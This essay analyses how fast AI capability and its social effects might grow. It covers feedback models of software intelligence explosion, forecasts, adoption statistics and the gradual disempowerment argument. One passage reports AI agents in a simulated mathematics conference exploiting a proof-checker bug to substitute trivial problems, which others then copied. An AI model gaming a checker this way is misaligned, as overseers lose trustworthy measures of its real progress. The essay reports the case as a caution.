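Scaling up means more computing power, larger models and more data. Researchers often measure it as effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra hardware. Each year chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, investment in them grows about 2.5 times, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. Together these multiply effective compute by about 11 a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to ten. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the yearly growth for the best models above thirtyfold, because they also count improvements made after the main training, such as teaching a model to use tools. Even at tenfold a year, effective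 compute would grow 10 billion times in a decade, and for every AI system running today, developers could then run more copies than there are people.

Nobody knows how much ability this growth would add. If each further step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute, tenfold annual growth gives only one step a year. Still, a few billion human-level systems running at high speed would arguably amount to a superintelligence, even if none was cleverer than a person. It is also uncertain whether the growth can last. Developers may run out of high-quality text later this decade. Models can generate more, but training them naively on their own output makes them worse, so developers increasingly train them in simulations and on practice tasks. The supply of chips, electricity and money would also have to keep growing.

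A new paradigm would replace a central part of today's method, in which developers train a very large network on mostly human-made data and then freeze it. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that this method cannot reach AGI without additions, such as the ability to keep learning after release. Additions may be enough. If they aren't, progress depends on a breakthrough, and nobody can predict when one will come.

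One possible obstacle is the abstraction barrier. *Superintelligence and the Social Order* argues that a modern model trained on just as much text, all of it written before Newton, would be highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity without calculus or the idea of universal gravitation. Today's models may depend on human concepts in the same way. If so, a superintelligence would have to form its own concepts from raw observation and test them against the physical world, and the speed of experiments would limit its progress. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis doesn't settle the question, because until people understand the argument, they can't tell whether it contains new concepts or an extraordinarily long arrangement of old ones.

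Collectives of AGIs could outperform their members, as a research institute outperforms any one of its scientists. A fully automated company might need fewer layers of management than a human one, because its chief executive could in effect talk to every employee. But human groups owe much of their strength to specialists who know different things, whereas today's AI collectives often consist of copies of one model with different instructions. It is unclear whether near-identical members can add much beyond speed.

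Recursive improvement can work through better code and chip designs, data and tools passed from one generation to the next, or a division of labour that frees resources for further growth. All of these need a reliable way to tell an improvement from a mistake. Genewein and colleagues cite a simulated mathematics conference in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and others adopted the trick. Some agents denounced the cheating and staged a boycott, but they had no way to stop the cheaters. A system that improves itself against a faulty test will get better at passing the test, but its apparent progress may be worthless.

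On every route, research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. It takes years to train that many people. A company with capable AI researchers could run 18 times as many of them within hours by taking computers off other work, or within weeks by installing more. Researchers have used a simple model from the economics of growth to study whether this would outpace the rising difficulty.

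### The feedback model

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider what would happen if AI took over all AI research while the stock of chips stayed fixed. In their toy model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers make the software twice as efficient, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, four researchers need four and a half months to write the 18 after that, and progress keeps slowing. But if each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second takes a month and a half, the third takes just over a month, and progress keeps speeding up. The dividing line between slowing down and speeding up is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many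 papers as the last.

For the general version, let A be the level of AI software, measured so that doubling A doubles the research labour that AI can do on the same chips. Doubling A has two effects on its growth rate. The extra labour multiplies the rate by 2^g, and the greater difficulty of new ideas divides it by 2^h. The growth rate is therefore proportional to A^(g − h). If we write d for g − h, and multiply by A to get from the growth rate to the growth itself, the result is:

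dA/dt = k × A^(1 + d)

Here dA/dt is the amount by which A grows per unit of time, and k is a constant that sets the initial speed. Each doubling takes 2^(−d) times as long as the one before. If the first takes T months, ten take T × (1 − 2^(−10d)) / (1 − 2^(−d)), or simply 10T when d is zero. Starting from four months, that gives:

| d | First doubling | Second | Tenth | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
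| 0.2 | 4 months | 3.5 months | 1.1 months | 23 months |
| 0 | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months | 40 months |
| −0.2 | 4 months | 4.6 months | 13.9 months | 81 months |

Ten doublings make the software 1,024 times as good. This takes less than two years in the fast case and almost seven in the slow case. At the second doubling the two cases are only about a month apart, a difference that would be very hard to measure reliably. Small errors in d matter because the same ratio applies again at every step, so the tenth doubling alone takes twelve times as long in the slow case as in the fast one. When d is 0.2, the intervals shrink so quickly that the model, taken literally, implies infinitely many doublings in 31 months. That is impossible, so the model must fail at some point before then.

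Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate the quantities behind d. Their median assumptions make g about 0.3. They express the difficulty of research through r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles, and d is positive if r is above one. Their median r is 1.2, which makes h 0.25 and d only 0.05. Doubling the AI labour then speeds up research by 23 per cent, but harder ideas slow it by 16 per cent, so research is about 3.5 per cent faster overall.

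That is a thin margin, and their range for r runs from 0.4 to 3.6. If g stays at 0.3 and the first doubling takes four months, ten doublings would take about 20 years with r at 0.4 and 22 months with r at 3.6. The median also depends on a series of judgements. A study of image-recognition software gave 1.4. Davidson and Houlden doubled this because more efficient training also allows more capable models, and raised it to 4 to include improvements that developers make after training. They then cut it to 3, and to 1.7, because the stock of chips would no longer be growing. Finally, they subtracted 0.5 because returns tend to worsen as a field matures, which left 1.2. If they had subtracted 0.75, the median would have fallen below one, and progress would be expected to slow down rather than accelerate.

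Their simulation starts when AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 copies that think 30 times as fast. They guess that software would then improve about eight times as fast as it does now. They assume that its efficiency currently doubles every three months, so the first doubling would take about 11 days. They also assume that r falls to zero as software nears a ceiling, which they place between 6 and 16 powers of ten above the starting efficiency. On these assumptions, they estimate about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in under a year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years of it would. Three years is roughly the time between the barely coherent GPT-2 and ChatGPT. The estimate assumes that nobody pauses for safety checks or legal advice, and they have little confidence in the exact numbers.

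The initial speed of progress can matter as much as the sign of d. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. Progress is already slowing, but software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year. That is close to today's overall pace, but it would start from systems that already match human researchers.

### Where the model breaks

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that a rapid rise to superintelligence relies on sustained acceleration in growth. He considers this an extraordinary claim and argues that its defenders have not supplied strong enough evidence. His reasons are that ideas usually get harder to find, one bottleneck can hold up everything else, and vast increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in what computers achieve.

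This argument is convincing against an unlimited explosion but less so against a short one, because ten doublings don't require growth to continue forever, and Davidson and Houlden already allow for ideas becoming harder to find and for a ceiling. But Thorstad is right about the burden of proof. A value of r based on adjusted data about image recognition justifies taking fast takeoff seriously but gives little reason to expect it.

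A more specific problem is that, in the model, additional AI researchers always help a little, however little computing power they have for experiments. This is because the formula, chosen for convenience, lets labour always make up for missing computing power, though it takes more and more labour to do so. If testing each idea instead takes a fixed amount of computing power, extra researchers just wait for computers. Then g is zero, d is −0.25 at the median difficulty, and ten doublings take about eight years.

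Nobody yet knows which assumption is closer to the truth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an inconclusive attempt to measure how well labour can replace computing power in AI research. It also cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs, so a shortage of computing power could limit progress early. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Better researchers might also waste fewer experiments.

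A related difficulty is that some algorithms help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is the computing power used for training. If T stays at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but further algorithmic improvements don't help until T increases. Real progress is less rigid, though they accept the evidence that past algorithmic gains came disproportionately at large scale. Estimates of r from years when computing power was growing quickly may therefore be too high for periods when it isn't.

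Experiments also take time, no matter who runs them. Training a new model can take months, and a chip factory takes years to build. If no doubling could take less than three months, the fast case in the table would take 32 months instead of 23, and progress would stop accelerating after the third doubling.

Assuming a fixed stock of chips is also pessimistic, because companies can use the revenue from better AI to buy more. Cunningham and colleagues add this economic loop to their model and find that it could in principle sustain an acceleration by itself. It is slower than the software loop and easier to interrupt. For example, local opposition in the United States stopped at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

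### How much AI contributes to AI research now

Cunningham and colleagues also try to work out whether the loop already sustains itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. They reason that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, and that this takes about a threefold increase in research effort. Tripling efficiency adds some 7 points to the ECI. For the loop to keep going without more people or chips, those 7 points must make AI useful enough to triple research effort again, which is about 15 per cent more research effort per point.

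The actual return seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was still unclear whether AI helped engineers. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Even if they were right, a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9 per cent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated, and conclude that AI progress does not yet sustain its own acceleration.

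The conclusion is sensible but fragile:

- The efficiency of algorithms may be growing faster than threefold. One estimate they cite is tenfold a year. With that figure and no other change, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and the loop would already sustain itself.
- Research effort may be growing faster too, which raises the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that goes to running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.
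- The 9 per cent is an average over 16 points. If the whole gain had come in the last eight, the recent return would be above 15 per cent. The calculation's authors expect the return to be rising, since a step between two weak models helps researchers much less than a step between two strong ones.

AI laboratories report that their models are getting better at AI research and doing more of it. In Anthropic's comparison of decisions made in AI research, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the models of 2025. In September the company reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated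 research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

AI can do a large share of the work without speeding up research much. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The two projects that Kirgis and colleagues gave to AI agents suggest that the remaining work may also be the hardest to hand over.

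The overall pace of progress shows no clear jump either. The best score on Epoch's index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year for the trend since September 2024. If AI had already doubled the speed of AI research, the best score would probably have risen faster, unless something else had slowed at the same time.

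A steady trend is only weak reassurance, however. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models self-improvement with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. When the number is above one, small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. This threshold does not correspond to a particular level of ability, and AI development could cross it before anyone sees an acceleration. Progress can also be rapid without compounding in this way, so speed alone does not show that the threshold has been crossed.

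A self-sustaining acceleration would not necessarily lead to superintelligence either. AI may speed up only those parts of AI training whose results a computer can check quickly. Suppose that training has two stages, each using half of the computing power. If AI made one stage need almost no computing power, the total needed would halve, then stop falling until AI learned to improve the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They also think AI is more likely to accelerate first in narrow skills, such as coding and mathematics, than in the broader skills needed across the economy. An AI could then produce spectacular mathematics while progressing slowly in messier fields, and it would not meet DeepMind's definition of ASI.

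### Forecasts

Forecasts in this field often mix the question of when AI will reach human level with the question of how long takeoff will last after that. Müller and Bostrom (2016) separated them in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of four groups of researchers conducted between November 2012 and May 2013, to which 170 of 549 people replied. The median respondent gave even odds that machines able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person would exist by 2040. Assuming such machines existed, the median chance of machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions was 10 per cent within two years and 75 per cent within thirty. Respondents from a list of the most cited AI authors gave lower medians of 5 and 50 per cent. The survey predates large language models and is weak evidence about AI now, but it shows that only a minority of respondents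 expected a takeoff of under two years.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected a much faster transition in its scenario *AI 2027* (2025). Its median estimate was eight months from an AI that codes better than any person to a superintelligent AI researcher, defined as one whose lead over the best human expert is twice that expert's lead over the median expert at a leading AI company. Superintelligence in every cognitive field would follow five months later. Davidson and Houlden estimate very roughly that their own model gives a 20 per cent chance of an even faster explosion. *AI 2027* is therefore aggressive but not absurd by the standards of people who take the feedback loop seriously.

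Other forecasts concern the start of the loop. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI that could build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent. Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026) describes a September paper by more than 20 researchers, whose tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. Both forecasts are about what AI can do and don't imply that progress would then accelerate. The research group METR asked about acceleration directly in August 2025 and received lower estimates. Experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records, gave 8 per cent.

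Forecasts of when AGI will arrive can differ by decades depending on how it is defined. Forecasters on the site Metaculus predict when the first general AI system will appear. To count, the system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test as well as robotics tests. MacAskill and Moorhouse recorded a median forecast of mid-2030 in February 2025. By July 2026 the median had moved to October 2032, even though AI had improved quickly in the meantime. The robotics tests may be part of the reason for the later date.

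The Forecasting Research Institute sets a higher bar in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), where AGI must outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert on its panel sees an 80 per cent chance that most panellists will agree that AGI exists before 2100. If it arrives by then, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The institute has also warned that its median expert substantially underestimates progress, judging by recent benchmark results, so these dates are probably too late.

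Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, rejects the premise behind most of the early dates. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) quotes him as calling large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed in September that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. LeCun's view is closer to the mainstream than it sounds, because the consensus is that today's method needs additions. Researchers disagree about whether those additions will be modest. But takeoff could begin soon even if LeCun and Marcus are both right. The feedback loop requires AI that is good at AI research, and a system could be good at that while lacking many ordinary human abilities. If human-level intelligence requires a different kind of AI, as LeCun argues, a system that is good at AI research might find it.

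## How quickly new capability changes society

A breakthrough in a laboratory changes society only once people put it to use, and that can take decades. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but electricity did little for factory productivity for nearly 40 years. Owners gained little from swapping a steam engine for an electric motor. The gains came after they rebuilt their factories around the production line, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could instead compress a century of technological progress into a decade, which would leave courts, parliaments and schools very little time to adapt.

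### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean minor. The essay argues that four separate things have to happen before a discovery changes society. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider process through which adoption grows, and it may require new laws, social norms and kinds of organisation. The measures in this table come from a talk by Narayanan.

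| Stage | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Benchmarks | Herding around popular ideas, the cost of computing |
| Innovation | Trials of how much a product helps professionals | Costly errors, unwritten knowledge |
| Adoption | Surveys of use | Habits, the time it takes to learn |
| Diffusion | Economic statistics | Reorganising firms, changing laws and norms |

Researchers slow invention when they concentrate on the same ideas. For decades most of them neglected neural networks, which now underlie nearly all leading AI. But Narayanan and Kapoor think that even if invention became arbitrarily fast, the stages after invention would still hold back its effects.

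Innovation is slow where mistakes have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but this took more than two decades because they had to learn on real roads. Laboratory tests can also mislead. Epic, a medical software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so developers may have to repeat this learning in each industry, or even in each firm.

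Adoption can look faster than it is. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but most of them used it so little that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Some of the slowness is deliberate. After automated trading apparently contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, regulators introduced automatic trading halts. Narayanan and Kapoor think regulators can and should intervene in this way whenever AI enters another area where errors do great harm.

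An obvious weakness of the comparison with electricity is that an electric motor could not redesign the factory. Firms regularly hire people without rebuilding anything, and an AI system that could read the files, attend meetings and ask colleagues questions might fit in just as easily. It would still have to learn each firm's unwritten knowledge, as Narayanan and Kapoor would point out. But each person has to learn it separately, whereas a system that had learned how one hospital works could apply most of the lessons at the next, unless privacy rules or the hospital's owners prevented it.

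### Replies to critics

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, was surprised that *AI as Normal Technology* barely discussed recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that many of the limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external" to the system, so it cannot escape them by improving its own design. An AI might write better code for itself, but that would not give it a hospital's permission to treat patients. In a footnote, they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. The admission is sensible, but it gives self-improvement more weight than their main argument does.

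They also argue that those who see rapid adoption confuse deployment with diffusion. A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but this does not mean they use it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of people on ChatGPT used them on any given day. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 per cent in 2023 to about 12 per cent in 2024.

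Thinking models are a weaker example of slow human learning than they seem, because part of the delay came from a badly designed menu. Use of these models shot up once GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to think. Other obstacles are much harder to remove. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous and well-known cost of not replacing it.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view, because it concerns what happens after invention. This is consistent, but it means that news from AI laboratories can hardly ever count against the view. They did make one prediction that tests of AI models can check, which is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.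 In a fundraising study by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI had a nearly threefold lead over professional canvassers. That doesn't refute the prediction, since Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected that people often give to charity voluntarily. But they also suspect that people are close to the limit of what is achievable at such tasks, and a gap that wide makes this harder to believe.

### A century in a decade

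The opposing argument starts with the growth of AI research effort, which MacAskill and Moorhouse measure by how many human researchers it would take to do the same work. Running a model of a given ability gets about ten times cheaper each year, and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5 times, so developers can run about 25 times as many AI researchers each year as the year before. AI research effort therefore grows by about 2,400 per cent a year, roughly 600 times as fast as human research effort, which grows by about 4 per cent.

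This growth makes little difference to science while AI can do only a small part of research. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it likely that AI will match the research effort of all human scientists within two decades, and perhaps well within one. From then on, total research effort would grow at roughly AI's pace.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate progress from research effort using a growth model that accounts for ideas getting harder to find and researchers duplicating one another's work. They calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold, nearly doubling each year. In their conservative scenario, effort grows fivefold each year once AI catches up with human researchers, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. On their model, that would produce more than three hundred years' worth of progress, which they call a technology explosion.

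Research also needs laboratories, equipment and time. To allow for this, they raise the required increase in effort to 10,000-fold, which the conservative scenario still exceeds by a factor of a thousand. They add that AI could reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of thought on designing the rest. These answers work where more thought can make up for fewer experiments, but more thought can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

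They also reply that overall progress depends on the average across fields, so a century's worth could happen in a decade even if medicine stood still. This is true of the total stock of knowledge, but it is less helpful for predicting how people will live. A decade that brought two centuries of progress in mathematics and five years of progress in medicine might meet the definition, but living through it would be very different from living through the changes of the twentieth century in ten years.

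The last step is an industrial explosion. Human labour has always limited how much a country can produce, however many machines it has. AI that controlled dexterous robots could remove this limit by mining materials, assembling parts and building factories, including factories that make more robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse think industrial output could then double every few years, or even every few months, judging by how fast manufacturers build factories and robots today. Energy would not limit this growth soon, since humanity uses the equivalent of only about 0.01 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. They expect growth to start gradually, because people would have to build the first capable robots, and today's general-purpose robots are still clumsy. The industrial explosion is probably the least certain part of the argument, because robot factories need land and permits, and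 local residents can block them as they can block data centres.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect asymmetric acceleration, in which technology speeds up but people still think, talk and learn at the old pace. They consider this more dangerous than everything speeding up equally, which would make the same history happen faster. They compare it to living through the technological change of the past century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. Superintelligent advisers could help, but leaders would still need time to understand their advice and decide whether to trust it.

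Institutions follow their own schedules, which can slow the adoption of new technology. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that one possible reason is a rule requiring the agency to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with MacAskill and Moorhouse that institutions change slowly, but the two pairs draw opposite conclusions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that slow institutions hold back the effects of AI, while MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the effects overtake the institutions. Which pair is right about a given effect depends on whether it has to pass through an institution first. Slow diffusion protects a society from changes that require millions of people to cooperate, but not from what a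 small group can do alone. A new drug needs a regulator's approval, doctors who will prescribe it and patients who will take it. A new weapon may need only one army, and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis.

### The bottleneck formula

Where every step is necessary, a simple formula gives the effect of speeding up only some of them. Computer scientists call it Amdahl's law, after the engineer Gene Amdahl:

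total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Here s is the share of the original time spent on the steps that AI accelerates, and k is how many times faster those steps become. Suppose a project takes ten years, nine for research and one for a field trial. If AI does the research 1,000 times as fast, the nine years shrink to just over three days, but the trial still takes a year. The whole project runs about 9.9 times as fast, and infinitely fast research would raise that only to 10.

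| Share accelerated (s) | 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90 per cent | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99 per cent | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

When AI handles 90 per cent of a process, speeding up that share 1,000 times instead of ten times less than doubles the overall speed. If AI then handles 99 per cent of the process, still at 1,000 times the original speed, the whole process becomes about nine times faster again. Past a certain point, the speed of social change therefore depends much more on how many steps AI can take over than on how clever it is.

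The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another and nobody rearranges them. In practice, people can often automate a slow step, as when one AI system checks another's work, or replace it, as a good enough simulation might replace the field trial. They can also overlap it with others. In 2020, manufacturers began producing Covid-19 vaccines before the trials had finished, so that doses would be ready if the vaccines worked. Where the law requires the step, as with the 15 days' notice, a legislature can shorten or abolish it.

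People may want to keep some slow steps, such as trials and elections, where ordinary people can still refuse what those in power have planned. Few people would miss the wait for a free judge, but defendants also need time to find witnesses and answer the evidence, and an appeal is useful only if somebody looks at the case afresh. Elections take place years apart partly because voters need to live under a government's policies before they can judge them. An AI system could count votes instantly and might even predict them accurately, but holding elections every week would not make the government more accountable.

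Keeping such steps will get harder as everything around them speeds up. In the ten-year project, the field trial took one year. Once AI has accelerated the rest of the research, that year is 99 per cent of the project, and a competitor who skips the trial finishes in three days. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something similar when a person has to approve every action an AI system takes. They think that in most cases the person either approves actions without checking them or loses out to a less careful rival.

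### How many firms use AI

The best figures on AI adoption come from a US Census Bureau survey of a nationally representative sample of firms, conducted every two weeks. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 per cent of firms used AI between mid-December 2025 and early May 2026, and that 20 to 23 per cent expected to use it within six months. Such expectations have been accurate before. At the start of 2025, about 9 per cent of firms planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June the actual share was in line with that (Federal Reserve, 2026).

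Older figures are not comparable, because until November 2025 the survey asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. It now asks about any business function. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that, on the old question, the share of users grew by 68 per cent in the year to September 2025. Adoption has therefore grown quickly, but from a low base.

Counting firms also understates how many people work where AI is in use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper covering November 2025 to January 2026, weights firms by their number of employees, which raises the share using AI from 18 to 32 per cent. By August 2026 about one in five of the smallest firms used AI, compared with more than one in three of the largest (Poleg, *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard*). Use is higher still among individuals, about 41 per cent of whom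 said in a separate survey in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. But a firm counts as a user if it has used AI for any business function in the past two weeks, so the figures for firms do not distinguish a company that depends on AI from one that occasionally drafts a letter with it.

More large companies are scaling up AI agents. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in *The state of AI in 2026*. Among respondents at organisations with annual revenues above $1 billion, 40 per cent said their organisation was scaling up agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 per cent. Agents remain concentrated in office work. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12 per cent of respondents were scaling them in IT and 3 per cent in manufacturing. McKinsey collected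 1,719 responses online from 97 countries in May and June. It asked people about their own organisations, so these figures deserve less weight than the Census Bureau's.

### More code, but not much more software

Software is the best place to look for bottlenecks, because AI is already good at writing code and developers record every later step. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized company with 802 developers in its records. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a public target for engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within twelve months. A pull request is a bundle of code changes submitted for review. The records covered 196,212 of them from January 2024 to April 2026.

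The company reached its target in the tenth month, when the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change for developers whose use of AI had not changed in the same month. They estimated that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by only about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came with months of further use. Two other statistical methods put the average gain at 14 and 18 per cent, and neither result was significant at the 5 per cent level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. They also consider their own results an upper bound for the industry, because the company was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on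 spending.

The extra code had to be reviewed, but while the number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the load on each roughly doubled. The company kept up mainly by using AI reviewers. The share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 per cent, while the share reviewed by any human fell from 89 to 68 per cent. People also looked less closely, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, so quality did not suddenly collapse, but these data would not show problems that take years to appear. Within a year, human review at the company had become the rubber stamp that Narayanan and Kapoor warned about, although nobody there had decided to give up human control.

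*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a much larger study, followed software through to release. It combined public data on more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's records of who used AI tools. It matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who appear not to use AI today may use it privately. Adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180 per cent, projects by 50 per cent and releases by only 30 per cent.

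They explain this pattern with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it. The elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other, and at 0.25 the answer is not very easily. As an illustration, take a single stage whose output is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the code that AI helps to produce and H is human effort such as reviewing. The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25, and the equal weights are chosen for simplicity. When X and H are both 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent, but even an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26 per cent. Once code is plentiful, almost all further improvement has to come from the human side.

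Demirer and colleagues found a further bottleneck among software users. Developers have added more new apps to the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased, and a growing share of new apps have almost no users. The new apps may be worse, or people may need time to discover them, but the data are not enough to distinguish these explanations. The study also excludes software that companies write for their own use, where AI may be more beneficial.

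### Delay or lasting limit

Electricity had done disappointingly little for factory productivity by 1910, but larger gains came later. The modest results from AI so far may likewise be the start of a long rise, or they may be close to a ceiling. Researchers could test this by following organisations that keep the same AI tools for several years. If output keeps growing, the organisations are still learning to use the tools, and the gains are only delayed. In a study by He and colleagues, developers got more out of AI as they used it more, but the models improved over the same months, and the researchers could not separate the two effects. When they added a made-up model release in August 2025 as a check, it appeared to matter as much as the real ones.

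New firms built around AI offer another test, because they have no old habits. If they ship far more than their older competitors and take their customers, the obstacle is old ways of working, and it will disappear as older firms change or close. If they stall at the same point as older firms, the obstacle is in the work itself. At the company in He's study, AI raised output by 44 per cent in code collections started since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12 per cent in older ones. This looks more like a delay caused by old ways of working, although the newer collections also use more modern technology.

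Human attention is more likely to be a lasting limit. People have only so many hours to use apps, and reorganising a software company does not create more. AI agents could become the main customers instead, but then the economy could grow with little human involvement.

Even a long delay would not guarantee a gentle transition. If diffusion took twenty years and takeoff took two, superintelligence would arrive in a society that was still learning to use much weaker AI. The rest of the adoption process might then go quickly, because the new systems could review code, redesign firms and run factories themselves. Today's adoption figures are weak evidence of how fast that would happen, since they describe AI that still depends on people to finish the job.

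## What happens when human work is no longer needed

As long as AI needs people to finish a job, those people can refuse. AI that could do nearly all human work would take that power away and so weaken mutual dependence, the first support of order. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over economies, states and cultures this way without anyone seizing power.

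### Gradual disempowerment

The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. A less visible influence matters more, which is that none of these systems can run without human labour and thought.
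3. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for that labour and thought.
4. Firms and states that keep people in their old roles fall behind those that don't, so even leaders who would rather keep them come under pressure to replace them.
5. Institutions that no longer need people drift away from what people want, and each one that drifts makes the others harder to correct.
6. In the end people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes in any way that matters.

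This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so Kulveit and colleagues think that making individual systems obedient would not be enough to prevent it.

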